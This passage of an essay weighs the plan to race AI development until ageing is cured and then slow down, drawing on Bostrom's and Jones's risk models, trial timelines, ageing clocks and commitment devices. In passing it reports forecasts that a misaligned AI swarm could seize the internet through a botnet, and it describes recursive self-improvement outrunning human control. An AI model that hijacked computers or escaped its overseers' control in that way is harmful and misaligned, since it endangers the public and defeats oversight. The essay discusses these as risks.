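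Simulated patients might eventually replace some real ones in drug trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes simulations that take a month or less. One start-up, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several trials in advance and got five of the first six right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Its one mistake was predicting success for a drug that lowers a cholesterol carrier in the blood but did not prevent heart attacks or strokes. Treatments for ageing could have the same problem if they improve blood test results without making people live longer, which is one reason why verifying a cure is hard.

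Some trials do go much faster. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* finds a typical development time of 7.2 years for rare-disease drugs, but the cancer drug adagrasib needed only 2.9. Cancer drugs are easier to test because doctors can see within months whether a tumour has shrunk. Patients with advanced cancer will also accept side effects that healthy people taking a drug against ageing would not.

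Bostrom adds that a treatment needs time to reach people around the world after passing its trials. He therefore doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly. He thinks such AI could well raise them first, by helping people make biological weapons or by raising the stakes between rival countries until they go to war. He treats this as a reason to keep any pause before the launch short, because the world would be more dangerous during it. His argument also counts against the hope that the cures will come first.

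### When dangerous AI might arrive

Amodei is much more hopeful about medicine. He wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. At today's pace, a drug would have to enter human trials about now to reach patients in 2036, and would have had to enter them around 2021 to reach patients in 2031. His forecast therefore depends on much faster trials, unless companies are already testing the right drugs. Curing most major diseases would save a huge number of lives, but it would not necessarily stop people from ageing.

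His dates for the danger are earlier. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as the one in the OpenAI incident, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would not kill nearly everyone, but he expects the potential damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards. By his forecasts, serious danger could begin at least four years before the cures arrive.

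Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect very powerful AI even sooner than they used to. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, an AI that its company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

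Lifland and colleagues take their main evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, a wide range for such an important input. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model. The surprise is a good reason to take the change seriously, but it does not justify trusting any model to the nearest year.

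Others who follow the field closely disagree more about timing than about where AI is heading. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

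If AI that outperforms top experts arrives at the end of 2027, the main results of rentosertib's current trial will still be nearly two years away. A treatment that the new AI designed on its first day would reach patients around the end of 2037 if it took the usual ten years. Even at adagrasib's speed, patients would probably wait until 2031. Dangerous AI will probably come first unless the forecasts of powerful AI are too early by most of a decade or trials become several times faster.

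However, whether the cures come before the danger is partly a matter of choice. Governments could slow down general AI now while medical research and specialised drug-design systems carried on. This would make the cures more likely to come first, but it conflicts with the plan to race first and slow down afterwards.

### Stopping in time

Even if fairly weak AI can find the cures, people still have to refrain from building stronger AI. This is not especially hard with a specialised system such as Insilico's, because software that designs molecules cannot design a better version of itself. But curing ageing may take a general AI scientist that can read the literature, plan experiments, write code and interpret the results. AI research requires the same skills, so an AI that could work out why people age could probably also help build a stronger AI.

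AI is already speeding up its own development to some extent. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. He warns that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems they build.

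Faster progress shortens the time between AI that can find the cures and AI that is very dangerous. If developers working at the old pace would take two years to get from one to the other, they would take 14 months at 1.7 times that pace and about ten weeks at ten times. Within that time, somebody has to notice that the AI is good enough, persuade everyone else to stop, and make sure that they do. Noticing may be the hardest part, because nobody will have proof that the AI's treatments work until the trials finish years later.

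The yearly risk may rise as well. A constant 2% a year makes sense if the danger depends on time, but it may depend more on how far AI advances. If the pace of progress doubled and the risk rose to 4% a year, a ten-year race would carry a risk of about 34%, slightly more than twenty years at the old rate. Faster progress might shorten the search for treatments, but it would shorten the trials much less.

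In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, although he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Such a limit could keep the gap between AI that can find the cures and AI that is very dangerous wide enough for people to stop in it. It would have to apply during the race phase, before anyone has the cures. If legislators waited until AI could find the cures and then took six months to pass a law, AI progressing at ten times the old pace would have become very dangerous more than three months before the law passed.

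## Working out how much to slow down afterwards, and when to start

A cure for ageing would lower the risk worth accepting to get superintelligence, but how far depends on what superintelligence could still offer. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, the highest acceptable risk falls by about nine-tenths. If people are somewhat impatient and expect superintelligence to double their quality of life, it falls by only half.

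### The threshold after a cure

Suppose treatments cut background mortality by 90%, from 2.5% a year to 0.25%. The average person could then expect another 400 years, and a successful launch would still raise that to 1,400. Bostrom does not work out this case, but his formula, p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), can be applied to it. With 10% yearly safety progress, the lower death rate reduces the threshold from about 19% to 0.0018/0.108, or 1.7%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 32 years to fall to 1.7%, compared with 9.4 years for the old threshold. About 8% of people would die during the 32-year wait, compared with 21% during the 9.4-year wait at the old death rate.

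So far this supports the plan. The picture changes with two assumptions that Bostrom uses in most of his later models: a 3% discount rate, and life after the launch being twice as good as life before it. The "after" figures here are again new calculations from his formulas:

| Assumptions | Threshold before cure | Threshold after cure | Wait from 50% risk, before cure | Wait from 50% risk, after cure |
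|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 19% | 1.7% | 9.4 years | 32 years |
| 3% discounting, same quality | 15% | 1.3% | 11.3 years | 35 years |
| No discounting, life twice as good | 19% | 2.0% | 9.2 years | 31 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 25% | 12% | 6.7 years | 13 years |

After a cure, people are very cautious if they are impatient but don't hope for a better life, or if they hope for one but aren't impatient. The threshold stays high only when the two are combined, because someone impatient for a better life loses something with every year of delay, however long they expect to live. Even if nobody ever died of anything else, before or after the launch, the threshold in the last row would still be 11%.

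*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, helps to explain this. It builds on an older result that mortality by itself makes people discount the future, since they may not live to enjoy it. In the last row of the table, people start by discounting at 5.5% a year, 2.5% for the chance of dying and 3% for impatience. A cure reduces the part for the chance of dying to 0.25% but doesn't change impatience, so the total falls to 3.25%.

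With the real death rate of about 0.75%, the cure matters even less, because most of the discounting comes from impatience, which a cure doesn't remove. On the assumptions in the last row, the threshold starts at 15.5% and falls to 11.3%.

The launch might improve life less after a cure, because a treatment that restored people's health would already have delivered part of the improvement that Bostrom credits to superintelligence. If the launch made life only a fifth better, the threshold with 3% discounting would be 5%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would be 22 years. A fifth seems more plausible to me than another doubling, though nobody has measured it.

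A continuing risk of dying in some other catastrophe also matters, because it has the same effect as ordinary mortality. If the world has its cure but still faces a 2% yearly risk of extinction, which a successful launch would end, the threshold without discounting is 17%, almost the same as before the cure. People would then have a good reason to cut the slow phase short.

### Why Bostrom's pauses lengthen only moderately

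Bostrom studies a more extreme fall in mortality in a fuller model, where the pace of safety research changes over time. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the actual system before anyone deploys it fully, so the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for three and a half months, and then at 25% for a year. By then the easiest problems are gone, and the rate drops to 5% or 10% for five years and to 2% from then on. The model keeps the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the mild caution described earlier.

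He then lets mortality plunge to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists. People already have all the extra years that he expects from superintelligence, so launching it can only make those years better. His results include these cases, all with 5% yearly safety progress before AGI arrives. The starting risk is the risk of a launch today, before any of that progress:

| Years until AGI | Starting risk | Pause at today's mortality | Pause after mortality falls | Pause after mortality falls, 1.5% discount rate |
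|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 0 | 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 5 | 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 10 | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 80% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 20 | 50% | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 80% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |

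At the 3% discount rate, most of these pauses grow by a few years, and only one grows by more than a decade. Bostrom's two reasons are that most of the safety gains come early, so a longer pause soon adds little safety, and that the 3% discount rate outweighs the mortality rate. Many of the pauses end after exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because research slows down at those points.

The pauses are less reassuring given the risk that remains when they end. In the first row, the fall in mortality lengthens the pause by five years but reduces the risk at launch only from 26% to 20%. Bostrom does not list these risk figures, but they follow from his schedule of safety progress. People who already expect to live for 1,400 years would accept a 20% chance of killing everybody to make those years twice as good.

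I doubt that many real people would do this. It makes sense in the model because 3% discounting makes 1,400 years equivalent to 33 present ones, so most of what they could lose hardly counts. Someone who thinks it should count has to reject the discount rate, which makes the pause far longer. With no discounting and no extra caution, the pause in the first row would be well over a century.

The pauses are often much longer in the last column of the table, which uses a lower discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom publishes no matching figures for today's mortality at that rate, so his results do not separate the effect of longer lives from that of the lower rate. Running his model for the first row with today's mortality and the lower rate gives a pause of about 18 months. The lower rate on its own adds only a couple of months, but combined with a cure it lengthens the pause to nearly 15 years.

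AGI could also make the world more dangerous. If it doubled the death rate, the pause in the second row would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

### The second gamble in Jones's model

Jones's one-off model lets us evaluate the two halves of the plan separately. The first half is the gamble already described, in which a planner with a risk aversion of 2 would accept a risk of up to 29%, mostly because the AI halves mortality.

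He does not consider a second gamble, but his equation also gives the acceptable risk for one. Suppose the first AI has halved mortality to 0.5% without changing growth, and a second would raise growth to 10% without lengthening lives any further. The planner should then accept a risk of at most 4.3% from the second AI. If the first AI had also raised growth to 10%, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 1.9%.

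This drop from 29% to about 4% is the strongest support for the plan in either the economist's or the philosopher's models. The planner becomes cautious mainly because the most valuable benefit, longer life, has already been secured. Having more to lose matters little. Before any cure, the same planner would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction for faster growth alone, so doubling everyone's life expectancy lowers the limit by only about half a percentage point. Longer lives make extinction a greater loss, but they also give people more years to enjoy the extra income, and the two effects nearly cancel.

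That caution would disappear if the second AI offered even longer lives. For another halving of mortality, from 0.5% to 0.25%, the planner should accept a risk of about 17% even with no increase in growth. A first treatment that added a few decades might therefore leave people almost as willing to gamble as before, if they believed the next AI would add centuries.

### When to stop using a risky AI

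In Jones's other model, where the risk is continuing, suppose the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. The planner keeps it running as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, which starts at 6 as before. With these figures, the left side starts at 6% and the right side is 10%, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to further growth, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

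How long that takes depends on risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1 (log utility), each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so the value of a year rises slowly and incomes have to grow 55-fold before the planner stops. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops once incomes have risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side starts at 12%, so the planner should never switch the AI on in any of these cases.

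Lifespan does not appear in this rule. If everyone lived twice as long, extinction would be twice as bad and extra growth twice as valuable, so the planner would stop on the same day. A planner following the rule does run AI first and stop later, but because people have become rich.

The cures can be added to the rule by counting each year's fall in mortality as a further benefit of running the AI. The highest yearly risk worth accepting is then roughly

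g/v + (yearly fall in mortality)/(discount rate + mortality)

This example extends Jones's model and is not one of his own results. Suppose ten years of running the AI would halve mortality from 1% to 0.5%, in equal steps, and that the discount rate is 1%. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner should accept a yearly risk of up to around 4% throughout those ten years. Once the cures are complete, the second term disappears and the limit drops to about 0.6%. If the actual risk is 1% a year, the planner races for ten years and then stops, as the plan proposes.

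Under log utility, the risk limit after the cures is about 1.4%, so a planner who faces the same 1% risk keeps going. This planner agrees with the other one about the race but not about the slowdown. In slides on AI and growth, Jones (2025) suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, as a possible explanation for log utility's high tolerance of risk. If he is right, the people running AI companies may see no reason to stop when most of their customers would want them to.

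Jones's planner stops for good because nothing in the model makes AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress to the model. Houlden corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in some of the new results a temporary pause is best.

### Slowing down before the cures arrive

A cure can affect how much risk people should accept even before it arrives. If they can see one coming, they can already expect to live longer, and a delay will lead to fewer deaths than it would without the cure.

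Bostrom gives an example. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even if nobody deployed AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching. If death rates fall by the same 90%, the delay consists of five years at today's rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, so it costs about as many lives as 9.5 years do now. At the 2.5% rate, about 21% of people would die, compared with 71% over 50 years without the treatments. With 10% yearly safety progress, a risk of 50% would meanwhile fall to about 0.3%. (With 2% progress it would fall only to 18%, so the long wait would achieve much less.)

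The example blurs the difference between slowing ageing and reversing it. Its 90% cut in death rates requires treatments that make old people biologically younger, because an 80-year-old who stopped ageing would still have an 80-year-old's chance of dying each year.

To work out how soon people should react, one can use Bostrom's model to compare launching today with waiting for the cure and then launching at the best time after it. With no discounting and 10% safety progress, the threshold stays at 19% if a 90% fall in mortality is certain but ten years away, because too many people would die before the treatments arrived. The threshold begins to fall when the cure is between six and seven years away. It is 15% with five years to go, 6% with one year to go, and 1.7% once the treatments arrive.

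People who face a higher risk should react earlier. With a starting risk of 50% and a cure ten years away, launching after 32 years gives the average person about 1,040 years of expected life, compared with about 910 for the nine-year wait that was best without a cure. If the cure is five years away, the longer wait gives about 1,160 years, while launching immediately still gives 700.

These results support Grace's point that caution should return before a cure is finished. As the race brings a cure closer, there is less to gain from continuing to race. Waiting to slow AI down until the treatments are available will therefore mean accepting too much risk in the years just before.

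Nobody will know five years in advance whether a medical breakthrough is coming. A commenter on Bostrom's post complained that he shows how much a breakthrough would change his results but never estimates how likely one is. His model can be used to work out how likely it would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose someone faces a 19% risk and would otherwise launch today. If the chance that mortality will fall by 90% in five years is above about 45%, waiting to find out is better than launching now. If the treatments fail, they can still launch then, and safety research will have lowered the risk to 11%.

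Bostrom replied to another commenter that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for AI. He added that AI short of full superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he takes as a further reason to pause as late as possible. This argument is reasonable while better AI is still needed to find the treatments, but it no longer applies once researchers have them and are only waiting for trials.

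The case for an early slowdown also fails if only the risky launch can bring the cures. Even if people foresee a cure, they will keep dying at today's rate during a pause until somebody launches. In the simplest model, the threshold stays at 19% however confident everyone is that superintelligence would succeed. People's behaviour should depend on how long they could expect to live if AI development stopped today. A treatment doing well in its final trials raises that figure, but a forecast that next year's AI will discover one does not.

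## Deciding what counts as longevity secured

The plan needs a switch point, from racing to slowing down, that people who distrust each other can check. A company that leads in AI has reasons to keep going, and its rivals won't stop just because it announces that ageing is solved. Campaigners who fear AI may declare a breakthrough too early, based on results in mice. Life expectancy without further AI would be the ideal test, but it is a forecast, and each side would make its own. The switch point therefore has to be an event that both sides can observe and that can stand in for the forecast.

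The table compares six candidates, using the same illustrative 2% yearly risk from racing as before. It assumes that human tests begin a year after a success in mice, that approval takes the usual ten and a half years from there, and that the treatment takes 25 years in all to reach most of the world.

| Switch point | What it would show | Years after success in mice | Risk from racing until then |
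|---|---|---|---|
| Success in mice | The treatment lengthens life in a short-lived animal | 0 | none |
| Successful human trial | Fewer participants die while the trial lasts | 10 | 18% |
| Approval | A regulator accepts the treatment for a named use | 12 | 22% |
| Fall in national death rates | The treatment works outside trials | 15 | 26% |
| Access for most of the world | Most living people share the benefit | 25 | 40% |
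| Longevity escape velocity | Gains are keeping pace with ageing | unknown | 2% more each year |

The dates could easily be wrong by several years. Continuing to race after a treatment succeeds in mice, until one is approved for humans, adds roughly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. But stopping at the success in mice is also risky, because only about one drug in 15 that enters human trials reaches patients. People might stop AI development and then find that they still needed better AI to design a treatment that works.

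### Mice

Wood's foundation aims to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice that start treatment at 18 months, when they have about a year left on average. Its first project combined four treatments and fell short. A second project, which combines eight, is in a pilot phase, but Wood thinks success is more likely in a follow-up that would finish by the end of 2030.

Other laboratories could repeat such an experiment within a few years, and mouse deaths are easy to count. Wood argues that even partial success would refute the claim that only superintelligence can deal with ageing. That would be a good reason to fund more experiments, but it would not yet have lengthened any person's life. He compares the target to treating 50-year-olds so that they live to 110 instead of 80, which is also far short of living for centuries.

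### Counting human deaths

Among 10,000 people aged 70 with a yearly mortality of about 2%, about 200 would normally die within a year. A treatment that cut mortality by 90% would reduce that to about 20. A comparison with 10,000 untreated people would make the difference obvious within a year or two, because chance alone would rarely move the 200 by more than about 30 either way. Even with only 1,000 people in each group, about 20 untreated people would die in a year, compared with about 2 treated people.

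The result comes so quickly only because this treatment makes people biologically younger. Adult death rates double with about every eight years of age, a pattern called Gompertz's law. A treatment that stopped ageing completely but repaired nothing would keep the 70-year-olds' risk of death at 2% a year, while the untreated group's risk slowly rose. After two years, there would be about 396 deaths among the treated and 414 among the untreated, a gap that could easily be luck, so a two-year trial could miss a complete halt to ageing. After five years, the figures would be about 960 and 1,140, which is a convincing difference.

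No trial of that length can show that an effect lasts for centuries. By the eight-year rule, a 90% fall gives a 70-year-old the death rate of someone aged about 43. If the treatment also stopped them from ageing, their risk of dying would stay at 0.2% a year and they could expect to live another 500 years. If they went on ageing normally, their risk would return to 2% after about 27 years. In both cases, about 20 people in 10,000 would die in the first year. It would take eight years for the yearly deaths to differ by a factor of two, with about 40 if ageing continued and 20 if it stopped. Doctors might be able to repeat the treatment, but results from the first dose can't show whether a second would work as well.

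If the gain is only 27 years, a trial could succeed brilliantly without making people as cautious as the plan expects.

Gompertz's law also helps explain why some demographers doubt that radical life extension is near. Halving the risk of death at every age, a far greater success than curing cancer, would add only about eight years to life expectancy. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen more slowly since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine markedly slowed ageing itself. On that view, slowing ageing could still secure long lives, but ordinary medical progress won't. Wood projects, as an illustration, that by 2040 routine treatments will make older people biologically younger by at least ten years. A ten-year reduction would cut their death rate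 by a little under 60%.

National death rates would be harder to dispute than a company's trial. If one older person in ten took a treatment that cut their mortality by 90%, deaths at those ages would fall by about 9% nationwide. The first people to take it would probably be richer and healthier than average, which would make the fall somewhat smaller. Many poor countries register only a fraction of deaths, so this check would work best where people already live longest.

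Longevity escape velocity is a poor point at which to switch from racing to slowing AI down. If mortality doubles every eight years of age, death rates at every age must fall by about 8% a year to keep an ageing person's risk constant. In rich countries they have usually fallen by 1–2% a year. Even a few years at 8% would be weak evidence of escape velocity, because a single treatment that added 27 years of life would look the same while it spread through the population over a decade, and then the gains would stop.

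The term "longevity escape velocity" is misleading. A rocket at escape velocity needs no more fuel to escape, whereas lifespans would keep growing only as long as researchers kept finding new treatments. If they needed better AI each year to find them, reaching longevity escape velocity would be a reason to continue AI development.

### Measuring age instead of deaths

Researchers want a measure that responds sooner than death rates do. The Barshop Institute (2026), which studies ageing, quotes one who is looking for "the blood pressure of aging". Most candidates estimate biological age, which *LinAge2* defines as the age at which people in a reference group have the same risk of age-related disease and death as the person tested. Epigenetic clocks estimate it from chemical marks on DNA, and proteomic clocks from proteins. Developers trained the earliest epigenetic clocks to predict calendar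 age, but *Do we actually need aging clocks?* points out that a clock that did this perfectly would be useless for assessing health, though it would help in forensics. Developers have trained many newer clocks on mortality data instead.

The lung drug rentosertib is a good test of how far to trust these clocks. Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) that six proteomic clocks "unanimously" showed a reversal of predicted biological age in 42 patients over 12 weeks. But only 21 of the 54 comparisons between doses and dates were statistically significant, according to Arab48's *دواء صممه الذكاء الاصطناعي يعكس مؤشرات الشيخوخة* (2026). The clearest effect came after four weeks, when predicted ages on some clocks were three to four years lower.

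All the patients had a severe lung disease that changes blood proteins, so a drug that helped their lungs could make their blood look younger without slowing ageing. The dose that helped lungs most was not the one that lowered the clock readings most. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the researchers accept that it remains possible. According to Inc. Russia, Neil Robertson and Tamir Chandra of the Mayo Clinic add in a commentary that a lower reading does not show that a patient will live longer.

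Epigenetic clocks have similar problems. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports that retesting the same person can move the result by 0.9 to 2.4 years. The researchers re-examined three studies in which one clock had shown people getting younger, and none of 11 other clocks confirmed any of the results. One older clock showed cancer patients getting younger after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Borrus and colleagues trust a result more when several clocks agree, especially the less noisy ones and those trained on mortality or the pace of ageing.

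A randomised trial gives better evidence, because averaging over a group removes much of the noise. In *Semaglutide Slows Epigenetic Aging in People with HIV-associated lipohypertrophy*, the weight-loss drug semaglutide lowered two epigenetic clocks trained on mortality by 1.4 and 2.3 years relative to placebo over 32 weeks, but nobody knows whether those patients will live longer as a result.

*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, applied 16 clocks to 51 studies of diets, drugs and other treatments. Nineteen treatments lowered epigenetic age overall, five raised it, and the rest had no clear effect. Giving up smoking certainly lengthens lives, but it registered on only one of the more reliable newer clocks. Sehgal and colleagues say it is still unclear whether short-term changes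 in the clocks lead to longer or healthier lives. Until someone follows treated people for long enough to find out, researchers can use the clocks to choose what to test, but a government can't use them to decide when to end the race.

### What approval would mean

Regulators currently have no way to approve a drug for ageing, so approval can't yet serve as the signal to slow AI down, even though it seems objective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no approved indication for ageing and no accepted measure of success for drugs against it, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory*, a report on a public meeting in May 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the European Medicines Agency does not recognise ageing as an indication either. Companies can record biological age in their trials, but the FDA still bases its decisions on how patients with a particular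 disease feel, function or survive, according to Mondaq's *The Eyes Have It*.

The first human trial of partial cellular reprogramming follows this route. The treatment, ER-100, uses three genes to make old cells behave like younger ones without erasing their identity. Doctors injected it into the first patient's eye in June 2026. NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* reports that the trial will have fewer than 20 patients and that the eye is a convenient place to start because it is relatively isolated from the rest of the body.

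The developer, Life Biosciences (2026), announced its first results in October. Three people with glaucoma had tolerated the treatment for 56 days, and two of them had improved on visual field tests. This is encouraging for a first safety trial, but everyone knew who was receiving the treatment, and people often do better on such tests with practice. If the FDA eventually approves ER-100, it will probably be for damaged optic nerves. Someone could then truthfully announce that a rejuvenation therapy had been approved, even though it had not lengthened anyone's life.

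Easier rules could get treatments approved sooner but make approval weaker evidence that they extend life. A proposed American law, the THRIVE Act, would create several levels of evidence for products that extend healthy life, the lowest requiring only a reasonable likelihood of benefit. Experts working with ARPA-H, a US health research agency, have suggested judging treatments by "intrinsic capacity", which covers thinking, movement, vitality, mental health and the senses. Improving it is a sensible goal for medicine, but a treatment could keep people active until 90 without helping them live past 95.

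A longevity pill for dogs may soon be approved before it is proven to work. ConsumerAffairs' *A pill to help dogs live longer moves closer to FDA approval* describes LOY-002, which could get conditional approval while a trial with more than 1,300 dogs is still testing whether they live longer. The company could sell the pill for up to five years on that basis. If the switch point were defined only as "approval", this sort of decision would meet it.

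Larger human trials are possible without new science. ARPA-H is funding a phase III trial that will test three existing drugs, including semaglutide, against ageing. Another proposed trial would give the diabetes drug metformin to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 to see whether it delays cancer, heart attacks and Alzheimer's disease. Its organisers have been seeking money for years, according to El Colombiano's *¡Increíble! Fármaco diseñado por inteligencia artificial redujo la edad biológica de pacientes*. Neither trial is likely to find a 90% fall in deaths, since millions of people already take these drugs and doctors would have noticed an effect that large. But the trials could establish how to test drugs against ageing, so that researchers could test a better drug without first having to develop the method.

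### Secured for whom?

A proven treatment secures long lives only for the people who receive it, and those still waiting would have good reasons to want the race to continue. Bostrom's threshold formula estimates how much risk each person should accept from launching AI. Assuming 10% yearly safety progress, no discounting and constant mortality until the launch, an untreated 70-year-old with 2% yearly mortality should accept a risk of up to about 15%. If a treatment cut their mortality to 0.2%, they should accept only about 1.2%. Someone so ill that they have a 20% chance of dying each year should accept 65%. If the actual risk were 10%, the treated person would want to wait 20 years, while the other two would want to launch immediately.

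Poverty has a similar effect, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't disappear. Poor people would probably also get the treatment last. A switch point based on access in rich countries would therefore end the race before the people with the strongest interest in continuing it had received the treatment.

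Bostrom also considers the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Suppose that radical life extension will arrive on a known date without AGI. People who will die shortly before then become much worse off relative to everyone else, since they miss centuries of life by a few years. Giving their interests extra weight favours launching AGI earlier, which counts against becoming more cautious as a cure approaches. But a launch would also risk the lives of everyone who could reach the cure safely, so once most people could expect to reach it, the extra weight would have to be very large to justify launching.

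People who have not been treated also gain from a launch only if superintelligence would get the treatment to them sooner than ordinary factories and clinics could. A believable delivery date a few years away could therefore persuade many of them to support a slowdown. It would do little to persuade those who expect to die before then.

Bostrom uses "full cup" for the view that life beyond about 70 adds little. Someone who holds this view would consider longevity secured once nearly everyone reached 70. That goal calls for better ordinary healthcare in poor countries and gives little reason to race to develop AI.

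### Moving the switch point

A promise to slow down "once longevity is secured" leaves both sides free to decide when that is. After the rentosertib result, people who want to stop AI could already point to six clocks that agree, and people who want to continue could answer that none of them measures survival. If a trial then showed fewer deaths, supporters of the race could reasonably ask for evidence that the effect lasts, and after that for access in every country. On the table's assumptions, moving the switch point from approval to worldwide access would raise the total risk from 22% to 40%. Opponents could instead declare longevity secured at the first success in mice, before anybody had a treatment.

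To prevent this, people would have to agree on the test before they knew the results. They might choose a randomised trial of 10,000 people aged 70 or over, half of whom would receive the treatment, and require that it at least halve deaths over two years. A board independent of both AI and drug companies would count the deaths. If about 200 of the untreated participants died, as expected, the treatment would pass if no more than about 100 of the treated did. This test could miss a drug that halts ageing without reversing it, and passing it would not prove that anyone will live for centuries. But since people should become more cautious before a cure is certain, an imperfect early test may be better than a conclusive one that takes decades.

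The agreement would also need a date on which the race ends even if no treatment has passed. Otherwise, every failed trial would extend the race, and people could accept its full risk without getting the longer lives meant to justify it.

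## Making the later slowdown binding

Even if everyone agrees on a test and an end date, those who are racing still have to stop when the time comes. They may have to give up a great deal to slow down as promised, even though the promise was easy to make.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but its maker will want to abandon it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses there anyway, dams to protect them will become worth building. People can foresee this, so they build the houses even if the government meant what it said.

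A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver where cocaine addicts could leave a letter confessing their addiction, which the staff would post if the writer failed a drug test. The philosopher Jon Elster's example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Homer's Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster later became more doubtful about applying this story to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he points out that people who write constitutions often try to bind others rather than themselves. A whole society also has no one outside it to enforce its commitments, as the crew did for Ulysses.

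### A promise that one planner would keep

A single planner who wanted the same things throughout would not need a commitment device. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, and in the extension of Jones's model described earlier, the acceptable risk falls sharply once the cures arrive. The planner can work this out before the race begins and will reach the same answer afterwards, because a constant discount rate never changes how much one future year counts relative to another. Racing and then slowing down is therefore not time-inconsistent in itself. (The planner with log utility, who faces a 1% risk and keeps going after the cures, is consistent too. A promise to stop from that planner would simply be false from the start.)

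The problem of the flood plain also arises when one group makes the promise and another relies on it. Voters, regulators and employees might tolerate a dangerous race because its leaders have promised caution afterwards. Once the cures arrive, those people can't withdraw their consent to risks the leaders have already taken. By then the leaders have already benefited from the promise, and keeping it would only be a burden to them.

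The leaders may also be different people. Ten years of racing and ten years of trials would span at least three American presidencies, and AI policy can change much faster than that. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the Trump administration removed rules requiring safety reviews of the most advanced models, then asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to government-approved users. Company ownership can change too. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). People who buy those shares will not have promised a slowdown, and many will have bought them expecting growth.

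A successful race would make the winners harder to restrain. The companies that found the cures would be rich and probably popular, and governments might depend on them for medicine, defence and tax revenue. Those companies would have the most to lose from a slowdown, and they would have more influence over it than when they promised to slow down.

Continuing may still look attractive in its own right. If people discount the future at 3% and superintelligence would make life twice as good, they would accept a risk of up to 12% after a cure, so they would launch at once if the risk were 10%. A company's owners have a further reason to continue, because they receive much of the profit while all eight billion people share the danger.

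Impatience can also return. Suppose a slowdown would reduce wellbeing by 10 units in its first year and raise it by 15 units later. Someone who gives everything beyond the present year 60% weight compares a loss of 6 with a gain of 9 when planning ahead, and chooses to slow down. When the year arrives, the loss counts in full, so the same person compares 10 with 9 and decides against it. This is true time inconsistency, because the decision changes without a new leader or new information.

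### A slowdown that never ends

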